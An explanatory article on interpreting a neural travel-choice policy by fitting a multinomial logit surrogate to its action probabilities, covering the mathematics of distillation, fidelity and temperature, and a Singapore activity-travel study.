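# Explaining a neural policy with a multinomial logit model trained on its choice probabilities

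## What is a logit surrogate of a neural policy?

A logit surrogate is a small statistical model that an analyst trains to reproduce a neural network's choice probabilities and then interprets in place of the network. Suppose a network imitates the daily travel of a city's residents. For a person at home at 7 a.m., it assigns a probability of 0.7 to staying in for the next 15 minutes and 0.3 to setting out. The analyst wants to know how the 0.3 depends on the hour, the person's job, age or income, and the time already spent at home. This is hard to learn from the network's weights, because even a simple network can have thousands of them and no single weight represents the hour or the job. The surrogate has one coefficient for each pairing of a named feature with an action, few enough to print in a table.

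### States, actions and probabilities

A network of this kind is a *policy*, a rule that gives a probability for each available action in each state. The *state* is the information the policy uses to assign these probabilities at one step. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, trained such a network on a travel survey from Singapore. Its inputs are the time of day, the current activity, how long that activity has lasted, the number of activities so far that day, the time since the person last left home, and personal characteristics such as age, income and type of employment. The actions are home, work, school, other activities and travel. An *action mask* sets the probability of impossible actions to zero at each step. In this network, someone at home can only stay there or start to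 travel, and work becomes available once they are travelling.

The last step inside the network turns one score per action into probabilities. If $z_a(s)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$, the *softmax* function gives

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a(s)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(s)}}$$

where the sum runs over the available actions. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so only differences between scores matter. Each difference is a *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities. For the person at home at 7 a.m. the log-odds of leaving against staying are ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Anything that raised the score for travel by 0.85 would make the two actions equally likely.

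If the person did leave at 7, the survey provides a *hard label*, which is one for travel and zero for the rest. The network provides a *soft label*, which is the full set of probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. A surrogate can learn from either or from a mixture. When it learns from soft labels, the network is its *teacher*, and machine-learning papers usually call the surrogate the student. Soft labels carry more information per case, because two people who both left at 7 have identical hard labels even though the network may have given one of them a probability of 0.3 and the other 0.9.

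### The multinomial logit

The surrogate's form comes from economics, where it describes people choosing among a few alternatives. A person attaches to each alternative $a$ a utility $U_a = V_a + \varepsilon_a$ and picks the alternative with the highest total. The first part depends on features the researcher can observe, and is a weighted sum of them:

$$V_a=\beta_{a0}+\beta_{a1}x_1+\dots+\beta_{aK}x_K$$

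The second part is everything else that affects the choice, which the researcher treats as random error. In the *multinomial logit* (MNL), these errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which a draw falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$.

The choice probabilities follow in a few lines. Fix the error of alternative $a$ at some value $t$. Then $a$ beats $b$ whenever $\varepsilon_b$ falls below $t+V_a-V_b$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+V_a-V_b)})$. Because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply across all the rivals of $a$. Averaging the product over the possible values of $t$ gives

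$$P(a)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-t}\exp\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_b e^{V_b-V_a}\Big)\,dt=\frac{e^{V_a}}{\sum_b e^{V_b}}$$

This is the same softmax formula, with utilities in place of the network's scores. The log-odds of $a$ against $b$ are $V_a-V_b$, which is linear in the features, so one can interpret each coefficient separately.

Rodríguez's *The Conditional Logit Model* distinguishes two versions of the model. In the one written above, the features describe the chooser and the situation, and each action has its own coefficients. In McFadden's conditional logit, the features describe the alternatives, such as the bus fare, and all the alternatives share one set of coefficients. A surrogate for the travel policy uses the first version because "7 a.m." and "employed" describe the state rather than any action.

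Train (2012), in *Logit*, calls the logit model the easiest and most widely used model of discrete choice, and attributes its popularity to a formula that is explicit and simple to interpret. R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, and Anthony Marley showed that Gumbel errors lead to it. In 1974 Daniel McFadden proved the converse, that independent, identically distributed errors yield the formula only if they are Gumbel. The model is therefore consistent with a population of people who each maximise their own utility. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, names this consistency, along with ease of computation, as the model's main appeal.

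McFadden's team also tested the model by forecasting use of San Francisco's BART rail system before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips, while the team's logit models predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. McFadden later conceded in Access Magazine that the forecast was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because the models overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. A logit that imitates a neural network can likewise get a total almost exactly right while describing some of the underlying behaviour wrongly.

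The random errors allow a probability of 0.3 to mean either that a person of this description leaves at 7 on three days in ten, or that three in ten such people always leave at 7 and the others never do. McFadden points out that the two are formally equivalent in random-utility models. The Singapore survey recorded only one day per person, so neither the survey nor a network trained on it can distinguish between them.

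The MNL also has a known weakness, called independence from irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two actions' probabilities does not depend on which other actions are available. In the standard example, given by Rodríguez, half of a town's commuters take the train and the other half split evenly between a red bus and a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, one would expect its riders to switch to the red one, but the MNL keeps the ratio of train to red bus at two to one and so predicts that two thirds of commuters will take the train. A softmax policy also keeps these ratios fixed when a mask removes an action, because the other actions' scores don't change. The surrogate and teacher therefore share this property within a given state. It becomes a problem when someone uses either of them to forecast what people would do if an option disappeared.

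### Learned features and named features

The resemblance between the two formulas goes further than the last step. Write $h_1(s),\dots,h_M(s)$ for the outputs of the network's final hidden layer. The score of an action is a weighted sum of these,

$$z_a(s)=w_{a0}+w_{a1}h_1(s)+\dots+w_{aM}h_M(s)$$

which has exactly the form of $V_a$. A softmax network is thus a multinomial logit in features that it has learned, or, as *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) puts it, logistic regression on features computed in the hidden layers. Wang, Wang and Zhao (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, state the same relation from the other end: the MNL is a neural network with zero hidden layers. They also treat the inputs to the softmax as utilities, on the strength of McFadden's result about Gumbel errors. That is a legitimate reading of the formula, though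 the network itself draws no errors and compares no utilities. It computes the probabilities directly. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2018), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Neural Networks*, add that the usual training objectives of the two fields coincide as well, so that ordinary deep-learning software can fit an MNL.

The surrogate therefore changes the list of features. The network's $h_m$ are mixtures of all the inputs and rarely correspond to anything with a name. The surrogate replaces them with the hour, the current activity, age and employment. This makes the model easier to read, but it can lose interactions between features. Suppose that, between 3 a.m. and 7 a.m., the network's log-odds of leaving home rise by 4 for employed people and by 1 for retired people. A surrogate with one set of coefficients for the hour and another for employment has to give both groups the same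 rise, somewhere between 1 and 4, which will be wrong for both. The analyst can fix this by adding a feature for "employed and 7 a.m.", but only after suspecting that the combination matters, whereas the network learned it in training.

### From compression to explanation

Researchers were explaining neural networks by training a second model on their outputs before the present wave of deep learning. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented Trepan, an algorithm that queries a trained network and builds a decision tree from its answers. Trepan treats the network as a black box, ignoring its internal structure, and can query it on invented cases where real data are scarce. This kind of work was called rule extraction.

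A separate line of research trained models to imitate other models for efficiency rather than explanation. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil trained one small network to reproduce the outputs of a large collection of models that was too slow and bulky to use. They called this model compression. In 2008 Percy Liang and co-workers trained a fast logistic regression on data that a slower, more elaborate model had labelled.

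Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its current name, distillation, and an argument for why it works. They argued that a model's knowledge can be seen as its mapping from inputs to outputs, which a model of another form could also learn. This is harder to see if the knowledge is identified with the parameter values, as people tend to do. Much of the mapping lies in the small probabilities. A network may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still a many times larger chance than of being a carrot. Soft labels, which are the network's output probabilities, keep this difference, while a hard label erases it. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels.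 The advantage shrinks when the teacher is overconfident, because its soft labels then look much like hard ones, as *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) observes. The same is roughly true of a travel policy at 3 a.m., when it puts nearly all its probability on staying at home.

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) applied the method to policies. Their teachers played Atari games and produced *action values*. An action value, often written Q, is the immediate reward for an action plus the expected value of what follows. The team converted these values into probabilities with a softmax that sharpened the differences between them. Across ten games, students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters scored about as well as their teachers. In the game Q\*bert, a student of the same size as its teacher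 scored 55 percent higher. A higher score is welcome if the goal is compression, but it would be a warning to anyone who hoped to understand the teacher by studying the student, since two players with such different scores are unlikely to be making the same choices.

Engineers still distil policies to save space. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025), for example, shrinks controllers for mobile-phone networks. Others use distillation to produce models people can read. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Black-Box Travel Mode Choice Model for Behavioral Interpretation*, distilled a model of commuters in Ann Arbor into decision trees. *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (2022) turned game-playing and control policies into systems of graded if-then rules. Liang and colleagues used an MNL. They credit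 Hinton's paper with retraining interpretable models on soft labels, but the students in that paper were also neural networks, and its stated purpose was deployment with less computation.

### Fidelity, accuracy and scope

The change of purpose also changes the measure of success, from accuracy to fidelity. *Accuracy* is how closely a model reproduces the real choices in the data, and *fidelity* is how closely the surrogate reproduces its teacher's outputs. Craven and Shavlik measured both on unseen cases and found that the two can differ. On a set of heart-disease records, the extracted tree classified 81.8 percent of patients correctly and agreed with the network on 94.1 percent. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree was correct in 87.6 percent of cases but agreed with the network in only 85.7 percent.

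Agreement on the most likely action is a coarse measure of how well a surrogate matches a policy. If the teacher assigns 0.55 to staying and 0.45 to leaving, and the surrogate assigns 0.95 and 0.05, they agree on the most likely action but describe very different behaviour. A measure that compares whole distributions detects this difference. The most common such measure is the *KL divergence*, $\sum_a p_a\ln(p_a/q_a)$ for teacher probabilities $p$ and surrogate probabilities $q$, which is zero when the two are equal and about 0.69 in this example. The literature uses its terms loosely. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) uses "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably, and *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as a loss, so lower is better.

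Zhao and colleagues argue that planners should trust a student model's explanation only if the teacher predicts well, the student follows the teacher closely, and the student also predicts choices it was not trained on. Those conditions suit an analyst who wants to learn about travellers. For a question about the network alone, only fidelity matters, because a faithful surrogate describes even a bad network well.

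A *global* surrogate approximates the teacher across all states, while a *local* one approximates it only near a single case. The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). To explain the network's output for the person at home at 7 a.m. this way, an analyst would generate many slight variations of the case, such as a later hour or a lower income, query the network on each, and fit a simple model that gives most weight to the closest ones. This is easier than fitting a global surrogate because a curved function is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, but the resulting coefficients hold only for that stretch. The surrogate of Liang and colleagues is global, so a single table of coefficients covers every person at every quarter-hour of the day. Its early-morning coefficients summarise the network's behaviour at that time across thousands of people,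 and they may not describe the person who has a 0.3 chance of leaving at 7.

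## How is the surrogate fitted to the network's probabilities?

An analyst gets from a trained network to a table of coefficients in five steps.

1. Collect a set of states. Liang and colleagues used those in the survey: 17,549 people in the training set, with 96 quarter-hours each, make about 1.7 million states.
2. Query the teacher in every state and record its probability for each action.
3. Choose the features. The Singapore surrogate has 32, which with five actions makes 160 coefficients. Some features are coarser than the network's inputs. The network receives the exact quarter-hour, while the surrogate has twelve two-hour slots and so cannot distinguish 6:15 from 7:45.
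4. Find the coefficients that minimise a loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's probabilities move away from the labels.
5. Check the surrogate against the teacher, preferably on people whose days played no part in the fit.

The surrogate also needs the teacher's action mask. No finite score gives a probability of exactly zero, so without the mask the coefficients for impossible actions drift towards minus infinity.

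### The loss and the blended label

The loss of Liang and colleagues has one term for hard labels and one for soft labels. Write $y_{ia}$ for the hard label of action $a$ in state $i$, $p_{ia}$ for the teacher's probability and $q_{ia}$ for the surrogate's, which depends on the coefficients $\beta$. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 divides the loss between the two kinds of label:

$$L(\beta)=-\sum_i\sum_a\big[(1-\alpha)\,y_{ia}\ln q_{ia}+\alpha\,p_{ia}\ln q_{ia}\big]$$

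Both terms multiply the same logarithm, so they combine into one:

$$L(\beta)=-\sum_i\sum_a t_{ia}\ln q_{ia},\qquad t_{ia}=(1-\alpha)\,y_{ia}+\alpha\,p_{ia}$$

This is a *cross-entropy*, the standard loss for fitting probabilities, with a blended label $t$ as the target. For the person who left home at 7 a.m., the hard label for staying and leaving is (0, 1) and the soft label is (0.7, 0.3). At $\alpha=0.5$ they blend into (0.35, 0.65), and training directly on that label would give the same fit.

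Over many similar people, the hard labels average out to the share who actually left. Suppose 40 percent of people in some state leave and the network's probability of leaving is 0.3. At $\alpha=0.5$ the target is 0.35, which matches neither the share who left nor the network's probability. Hinton and colleagues recommended keeping a small weight on the correct labels, because a small student cannot match the soft labels exactly and they found that erring towards the right answer helps. This is useful for accurate prediction, but it biases a surrogate meant to explain the network, so $\alpha=1$ is the natural choice for explanation. Liang and colleagues tried $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 1.

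Because the loss is linear in the labels, any logit program that accepts weights can fit soft labels. For example, the analyst enters the 7 a.m. state twice, once as "stayed" with weight 0.7 and once as "left" with weight 0.3. Buis's *FMLOGIT* provides a routine for the statistics package Stata that accepts the proportions directly, and CRAN's *Package ‘fracreg’* (2026) describes one for R.

### Minimising the KL divergence

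At $\alpha=1$ the loss in a single state splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_a p_a\ln q_a=-\sum_a p_a\ln p_a+\sum_a p_a\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}$$

The first part is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, which measures how undecided the teacher is and doesn't depend on the surrogate's coefficients. The second is the KL divergence from teacher to surrogate. Minimising the total loss therefore minimises the KL divergence averaged over the collected states, and the loss can never fall below the average entropy. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 the entropy is 0.61, so a loss of 0.65 in that state might look poor but means a divergence of only 0.04.

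The KL divergence is not symmetric. If the teacher gives leaving a probability of 0.1 and the surrogate gives it 0.001, the divergence is 0.37, but if the two probabilities are swapped, it is 0.10. Underestimating a choice the teacher makes fairly often therefore increases the divergence more than overestimating one it rarely makes, and a surrogate that cannot match the teacher everywhere will tend to spread its probability too widely.

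### Matching averages

At the minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to every coefficient is zero. In one state, $\ln q_b=V_b-\ln\sum_c e^{V_c}$. Raising $V_a$ by a small amount changes $\ln q_a$ at the rate $1-q_a$ and every other $\ln q_b$ at the rate $-q_a$. Weighting these rates by the labels, which sum to one, gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial V_a}\Big(-\sum_b p_b\ln q_b\Big)=q_a-p_a$$

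The coefficient $\beta_{ak}$ enters $V_a$ multiplied by the feature $x_k$. Adding up over the states and setting the slope to zero yields the first-order condition:

$$\sum_i x_{ik}\,q_{ia}=\sum_i x_{ik}\,p_{ia}\quad\text{for every feature }k\text{ and action }a$$

So for every feature and action, the feature-weighted average probability is the same in the surrogate and the teacher. The intercept is a feature that always equals one, so the average probability of travel over all the states must match. For a feature that is one between 6 and 8 a.m. and zero otherwise, the average probability of travel in those two hours must also match. If the fit has no penalty on large coefficients, an analyst who finds a gap between the averages knows that the optimisation has not finished. Many programs apply such a penalty by default, and it leaves a gap even after the optimisation has finished.

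The condition applies only to features in the model, not to combinations of them. In the earlier example, the network's log-odds of leaving home rise by 4 for employed people and by 1 for retired people between 3 and 7 a.m. If both groups start from a 1 percent chance, they reach 35.5 and 2.7 percent. If the groups are also equal in size and the surrogate has no feature for "employed and 7 a.m.", the best fit gives both groups a log-odds rise of 3.33. The surrogate's average probabilities for each hour and each group match the network's exactly, but it gives retired people at 3 a.m. a 0.13 percent chance of leaving, about an eighth of the network's figure. The fitting method makes these averages match, so their agreement is not evidence that the surrogate is faithful.

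McFadden notes that the log-likelihood of the MNL, which is this loss with its sign reversed, is strictly concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a lesser peak. Two analysts with the same states, features and labels will therefore find the same coefficients, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others and both analysts set all the coefficients of the same base action to zero. They need a base action because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Two training runs of a neural network from different starting points, however, usually end with different weights.

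### A best approximation

When economists fit a logit to survey data, they often assume that people choose according to the formula, so the estimates approach the true coefficients as the sample grows. A neural network contains no coefficient for "7 a.m.", so the surrogate has no true value to recover, even when its fit has a unique solution.

What the estimates approach in that case is a question that White answered in Econometrica (1982). If the model is wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, though that limit may not be the quantity the researcher wanted. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) gives the short version of the argument. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood approaches a constant minus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model, so the estimate approaches the parameter value with the smallest divergence.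 The lecture describes the result as a projection of the truth onto the model. For the surrogate, the limit is the set of coefficients that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a p(a\mid s)\ln\frac{p(a\mid s)}{q_\beta(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

where the average runs over whatever distribution of states the analyst sampled from, so a different distribution generally gives different coefficients. More data from the same source will pin the limit down more precisely but will not move it any closer to the network.

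Economists also have a direct counterpart to the fit at $\alpha=1$. *Multivariate Fractional Regression Estimation of Econometric Share Models* (Mullahy, 2010) fits the multinomial logit formula to shares, such as the fractions of a household's financial assets held in each of ten categories. The method allows shares of exactly zero or one, and it recovers the true coefficients as long as the formula for the average share is correct, even if the rest of the statistical model is wrong. A surrogate generally doesn't meet that condition, because the network's log-odds are not linear in the named features.

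White showed that the usual significance tests are invalid when the model is wrong. Mullahy recommends robust or bootstrap standard errors, since shares vary less than the all-or-nothing choices that the ordinary formulas assume. Liang and colleagues used a bootstrap, refitting the surrogate 100 times, each time on a random draw, with replacement, of 80 percent of the observations. They reported the range that covers the middle 95 percent of the results. With purely soft labels from a fixed network, refitting on the same states would give the same coefficients every time. The range therefore measures only how much the coefficients depend on which observations are in the sample, and it can be narrow even when the surrogate fits the network badly.

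### A worked example, and the effect of temperature

Consider a policy with three actions and a single feature that is either 0 or 1. The teacher's probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) when the feature is 0, and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when it is 1. Taking the third action as the base, the intercepts are the log-odds at 0:

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2}=0.916,\qquad \ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}=0.405$$

The slopes are the changes in the log-odds when the feature goes from 0 to 1:

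$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1}-0.916=1.030,\qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}-0.405=0.288$$

Four coefficients reproduce four independent log-odds, so the fit is exact regardless of how many states of each kind the analyst collected. The second slope is positive even though the probability of the second action falls from 0.3 to 0.2, because the base action's probability falls by a larger proportion. If the analyst had recorded only the teacher's most likely action, the label would have been the first action in both cases, and the feature would have appeared to have no effect.

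Distillation often softens the labels first. Hinton and colleagues divide every score by a *temperature* $T$ before applying the softmax. At $T=2$, the teacher's probabilities become roughly (0.415, 0.322, 0.263) and (0.523, 0.279, 0.198). A surrogate trained on these has intercepts of 0.458 and 0.203 and slopes of 0.515 and 0.144, exactly half the earlier values. Someone comparing the two tables might conclude that the second policy responds half as strongly to the feature, although both come from the same network.

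Discrete-choice modellers know this ambiguity as the scale of the error. In the random-utility story, the analyst can let the Gumbel errors be larger or smaller by including a scale parameter $\mu$, which changes the formula to

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\mu V_a}}{\sum_b e^{\mu V_b}}$$

Bierlaire points out in *Derivation of the logit model* that data can determine only the products of $\mu$ and the coefficients, so modellers usually set $\mu$ to 1. Temperature $T$ is $1/\mu$. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the error as $\pi^2/(6\mu^2)$, so raising $T$ from 1 to 2 quadruples the variance, from 1.64 to 6.58, and doubles the standard deviation. The coefficients halve because they are measured in units of the error. Their ratios stay the same, so the first slope is about 3.6 times the second at either temperature.

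Hinton and colleagues avoid the halving by using the same temperature in the student's softmax during training and setting it back to 1 afterwards, which restores the original four coefficients in the example. When they also train on hard labels, they multiply the soft part of the loss by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$ and the hard labels would otherwise dominate at high temperatures. Liang and colleagues use no temperature in their loss, so their coefficients are on the network's own scale.

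When the surrogate cannot match the teacher exactly, temperature changes the fitted weights by more than a common scale factor. Hinton and colleagues show that at very high temperatures, the gradient for each action becomes proportional to the difference between the student's score and the teacher's, after both have been centred on zero. Training then amounts to minimising squared differences between the centred scores, which is ordinary linear regression if the surrogate's scores are weighted sums of features.

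### Regressing the log-odds

An analyst can also run that regression directly by computing the teacher's log-odds of each action against the base action in every state and regressing them on the features. A formula gives the coefficients, so no iterative search is necessary.

Joseph Berkson proposed the idea in 1944 for yes-or-no outcomes. As McFadden describes the method, the researcher groups repeated observations of the same situation, takes the log-odds of the observed frequencies, and fits a line by weighted least squares. With $n$ observations and a true probability $P$, the sampling error in the log-odds has a variance of about $1/(nP(1-P))$, so frequencies near one half are the most reliable on this scale and get the most weight. Henri Theil extended the method to several alternatives in 1969. The method needs repeated observations because a single survey response has a frequency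 of zero or one, which makes its log-odds infinite. McFadden notes that satisfactory grouping is often impossible with more than three or four explanatory variables. Berkson defended the approach for decades. *Minimum Chi-Square, not Maximum Likelihood!* (Berkson, 1980) argues against the primacy of maximum likelihood, the principle behind the cross-entropy fit.

A neural teacher removes the obstacle. Its softmax gives every available action a probability strictly between zero and one, so the log-odds are finite in every state. The weights were originally needed to account for sampling error. The teacher's probabilities have none, so the weights now reflect only which mismatches the analyst cares about.

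An unweighted regression penalizes an error of 1 in the log-odds equally whatever the teacher's probability $p$. Such an error could give the surrogate a probability of 0.73 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.0027 when $p$ is 0.001. The KL divergence is about 170 times as large in the first case. For small errors between two actions, the divergence is roughly $\tfrac12 p(1-p)$ times the squared error in the log-odds, so a cross-entropy fit behaves much like a regression with Berkson's weights.

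The choice of method can change the coefficients a great deal. Suppose the network's probability of leaving home is 0.001 at 3 a.m., 0.12 at 5 a.m. and 0.30 at 7 a.m., and the surrogate has an intercept and one coefficient on time, measured in two-hour steps. With equal numbers of states at each time, the two methods give the following probabilities.

| | Network | Cross-entropy fit | Unweighted log-odds regression |
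|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 5 a.m. | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| 7 a.m. | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.445 |
| Coefficient per two hours | | 1.61 | 3.03 |

The regression is nearly right at 3 a.m., when hardly anyone leaves, but badly wrong at 7. Unlike the cross-entropy fit, it also fails to match the network's mean probability, giving 0.162 instead of 0.140. The cross-entropy fit is better at 5 and 7 but gives a 3 a.m. departure 18 times the network's probability. If each hour had its own coefficient, both methods would reproduce all three of the network's probabilities. A large difference between the two sets of coefficients is therefore an easily computed sign that the features are inadequate.

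The cross-entropy fit seems the better default for describing ordinary days. The log-odds of very unlikely actions may also be unreliable. Hinton and colleagues observe that training hardly constrains a network's most negative scores, so these may be mostly noise, though they may also hold useful information. In their digit experiments, all temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two layers. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. They took this to suggest that a student too small to learn everything can benefit from ignoring the most negative scores. A logit surrogate is smaller still, but the same temperatures may not suit it.

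### Which states to use

All of these calculations take the set of states as given. The states can come from logged data or from simulations in which either the teacher or the surrogate acts.

Logged states, such as those in the Singapore survey, are situations that real people were in. Only these states have hard labels, since nobody knows what a resident would have done in a simulated situation, so the other two sources require $\alpha=1$. Simulating the travel policy is easy because the chosen action determines the next state. If a person stays at home, for example, the time spent there grows by a quarter of an hour. The analyst starts a simulated resident at midnight, then draws an action from the network's probabilities and updates the state for each of the day's 96 quarter-hours. These runs show how the network behaves in the states its own actions lead to, which will differ from those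 in the survey wherever it imitates people imperfectly.

The argument for training on states from the surrogate's own runs is that errors accumulate. In the table above, the cross-entropy surrogate gives leaving home at 3 a.m. a probability of 0.018 per quarter-hour. If that rate held for two hours, about one simulated resident in seven would have left, compared with fewer than one in a hundred under the network. The surrogate would then have to choose actions for people who are out in the middle of the night, a situation almost absent from its training data. DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by adding such states to the data. The analyst fits a surrogate to states from the network's runs, lets the surrogate act, has the network label the states it reaches, adds these to the data and refits, then repeats the process. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations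 with Large Language Models*, used DAgger to distil policies into decision trees, from which a language model then wrote explanations.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches by fitting roughly 40,000 small policies, including linear ones, to neural teachers. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, students trained with DAgger earned more reward than students trained only on the teacher's states (behaviour cloning). On Atari games, the best results came from Q-DAgger, which gives more weight to states where the worst action would lose a lot of reward. Q-DAgger needs the teacher's action values. Kohler and colleagues note that PPO, which Liang and colleagues used to train their travel policy, does not provide these values, so an analyst would have to estimate them separately.

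DAgger also needs a teacher that can be queried repeatedly. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents a method for cases where only a fixed set of recorded runs is available. It penalises squared differences between the original and surrogate policies' probabilities and adds a term for each action's *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. The motivating example is a trading policy. On most days it hardly matters whether the policy buys, so a simple surrogate should use its limited capacity on the few moments that produce most of the profit.

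These comparisons measure how well a student performs when it acts, but an analyst who only wants to interpret the coefficients may never let the surrogate act. DAgger has a drawback for that purpose, because a surrogate that cannot match the network everywhere would lose some fidelity on ordinary mornings to improve on nights that no resident or network produces. States from the survey are suitable for studying how the network represents the surveyed population, while those from the teacher's runs are better for studying the days that the network generates. DAgger is the better choice if the surrogate will replace the network in a simulation.

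Wherever the training data comes from, it should include every kind of situation the surrogate is supposed to describe. Hinton and colleagues removed all the 3s from the images they used to train a student on a teacher's soft labels. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mainly because its intercept for "3" was much too low. Fitting matches the student's average probability for each digit to the teacher's, and the teacher's average probability of a 3 was very small on images that contained none. Raising the intercept by 3.5 reduced the number of misclassified threes to 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

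## What did the Singapore travel study do, and why did the network's probabilities make better labels?

Liang and colleagues wanted to model how activities and trips follow one another through a person's day, in a form that planners could interpret. Their preprint appeared in March 2025, and Travel Behaviour and Society published the study in 2026. The results below are from the preprint. Their MNL surrogate predicted real days better when it was trained on the policy network's probabilities than when it was trained on people's observed choices. This is surprising because observed choices are what the surrogate had to predict.

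### The survey and the state

The data came from a 2012–13 travel survey in which 21,936 people each recorded a single day. Liang and colleagues coded each of the day's 96 quarter-hours as one of the policy's five actions. They used 17,549 people for training and 4,387 for testing. Travel diaries are prone to recall errors and non-response, and they cover few days per person, according to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of models of route and activity choice.

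The policy's choice depends only on the current state, so the state has to contain every fact about the day so far that affects that choice, including how long the current activity has lasted. Suppose the state left out both the duration and the time of day, and the average stay at work was nine hours, or 36 quarter-hours. The policy would then have to give leaving the same probability, 1/36, in every quarter-hour, and about 11 percent of workers would go home within an hour of arriving. Including the duration lets the policy make early departures rare and late ones common.

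The state does not include what a person still has to do that day. Tran and colleagues give the example of a parent who must drop a child at school before a deadline and then get to work. Without a record of the deadline, the network cannot distinguish this parent from anyone else with the same recorded characteristics, so at best it can give a probability that is right on average for all of them.

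The action mask at least spares the network from having to learn that nobody gets from home to work without travelling.

### Training the policy network

The simplest way to train a policy on such data is *behaviour cloning*, which treats each recorded quarter-hour as a separate case and trains the network to predict the recorded action from the state. An ordinary MNL learns from the same cases in the same way, but has no hidden layers. According to Tran and colleagues, the main weakness of behaviour cloning is that errors accumulate once a simulation enters states absent from the training data.

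Liang and colleagues used behaviour cloning for comparison. Their teacher came from *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2018. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward for each action and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour probable. Two members of the Singapore team had already applied the adversarial version to taxi routes in Shanghai. As Zhao and Liang (2022), in *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Route Choice Modeling*, explain, the underlying model makes the probability of a whole sequence $x$ proportional to the exponential of its total reward $R(x)$:

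$$P(x)=\frac{e^{R(x)}}{\sum_{x'}e^{R(x')}}$$

This is the MNL formula with entire days as the alternatives. Five actions over 96 steps allow about $10^{67}$ sequences before the mask removes the impossible ones. Zhao and Liang note that dynamic programming can calculate the sum over sequences exactly, but that this takes a lot of computation in large problems. The adversarial method avoids the calculation by training a policy to generate sample sequences, and alternates between two networks.

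1. The policy network simulates days, drawing each action from its own probabilities and updating the state.
2. A reward network gives a score $f(s,a)$ to each pair of state and action, whether the pair comes from the survey or from a simulation. The score determines an estimated probability that the pair is real, $D=e^{f}/(e^{f}+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the policy's probability for the action. Training adjusts $f$ so that $D$ is high for real pairs and low for simulated ones.
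3. The policy network changes its probabilities to collect more of the reward $\ln D-\ln(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f-\ln\pi$. The term $-\ln\pi$ is largest for actions the policy rarely takes, so it discourages the policy from settling on one action.

Training has succeeded when the reward network can do no better than $D=0.5$ for any state-action pair, which means the policy produces each pair as often as it appears in the survey. Tran and colleagues point out that this method compares complete simulated trajectories with real ones, not just the next action, so it can reduce the errors that build up over a simulation. In Shanghai, the method predicted routes better than behaviour cloning and conventional choice models, even to destinations absent from the training data.

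### Results on held-out people

Liang and colleagues tested each model by simulating whole days for people outside the training set, drawing an action at random from the model's probabilities at each step. They measured accuracy as the share of quarter-hours in which the simulated day matched the recorded one.

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNL | Recorded choices | 0.749 |
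| Behaviour-cloning network | Recorded choices | 0.773 |
| Policy network (the teacher) | Recorded days, by adversarial training | 0.804 |
| Surrogate, $\alpha=0$ | Recorded choices | 0.750 |
| Surrogate, $\alpha=1$ | The policy network's probabilities | 0.775 |

Simulating a whole day is much harder than predicting the next quarter-hour. A commuter who makes two trips changes activity only four times, from home to travel to work to travel to home. A rule that always predicted "no change" from the real previous state would therefore be wrong in only four quarter-hours. In a whole-day simulation that started at home, the same rule would keep the commuter at home until midnight.

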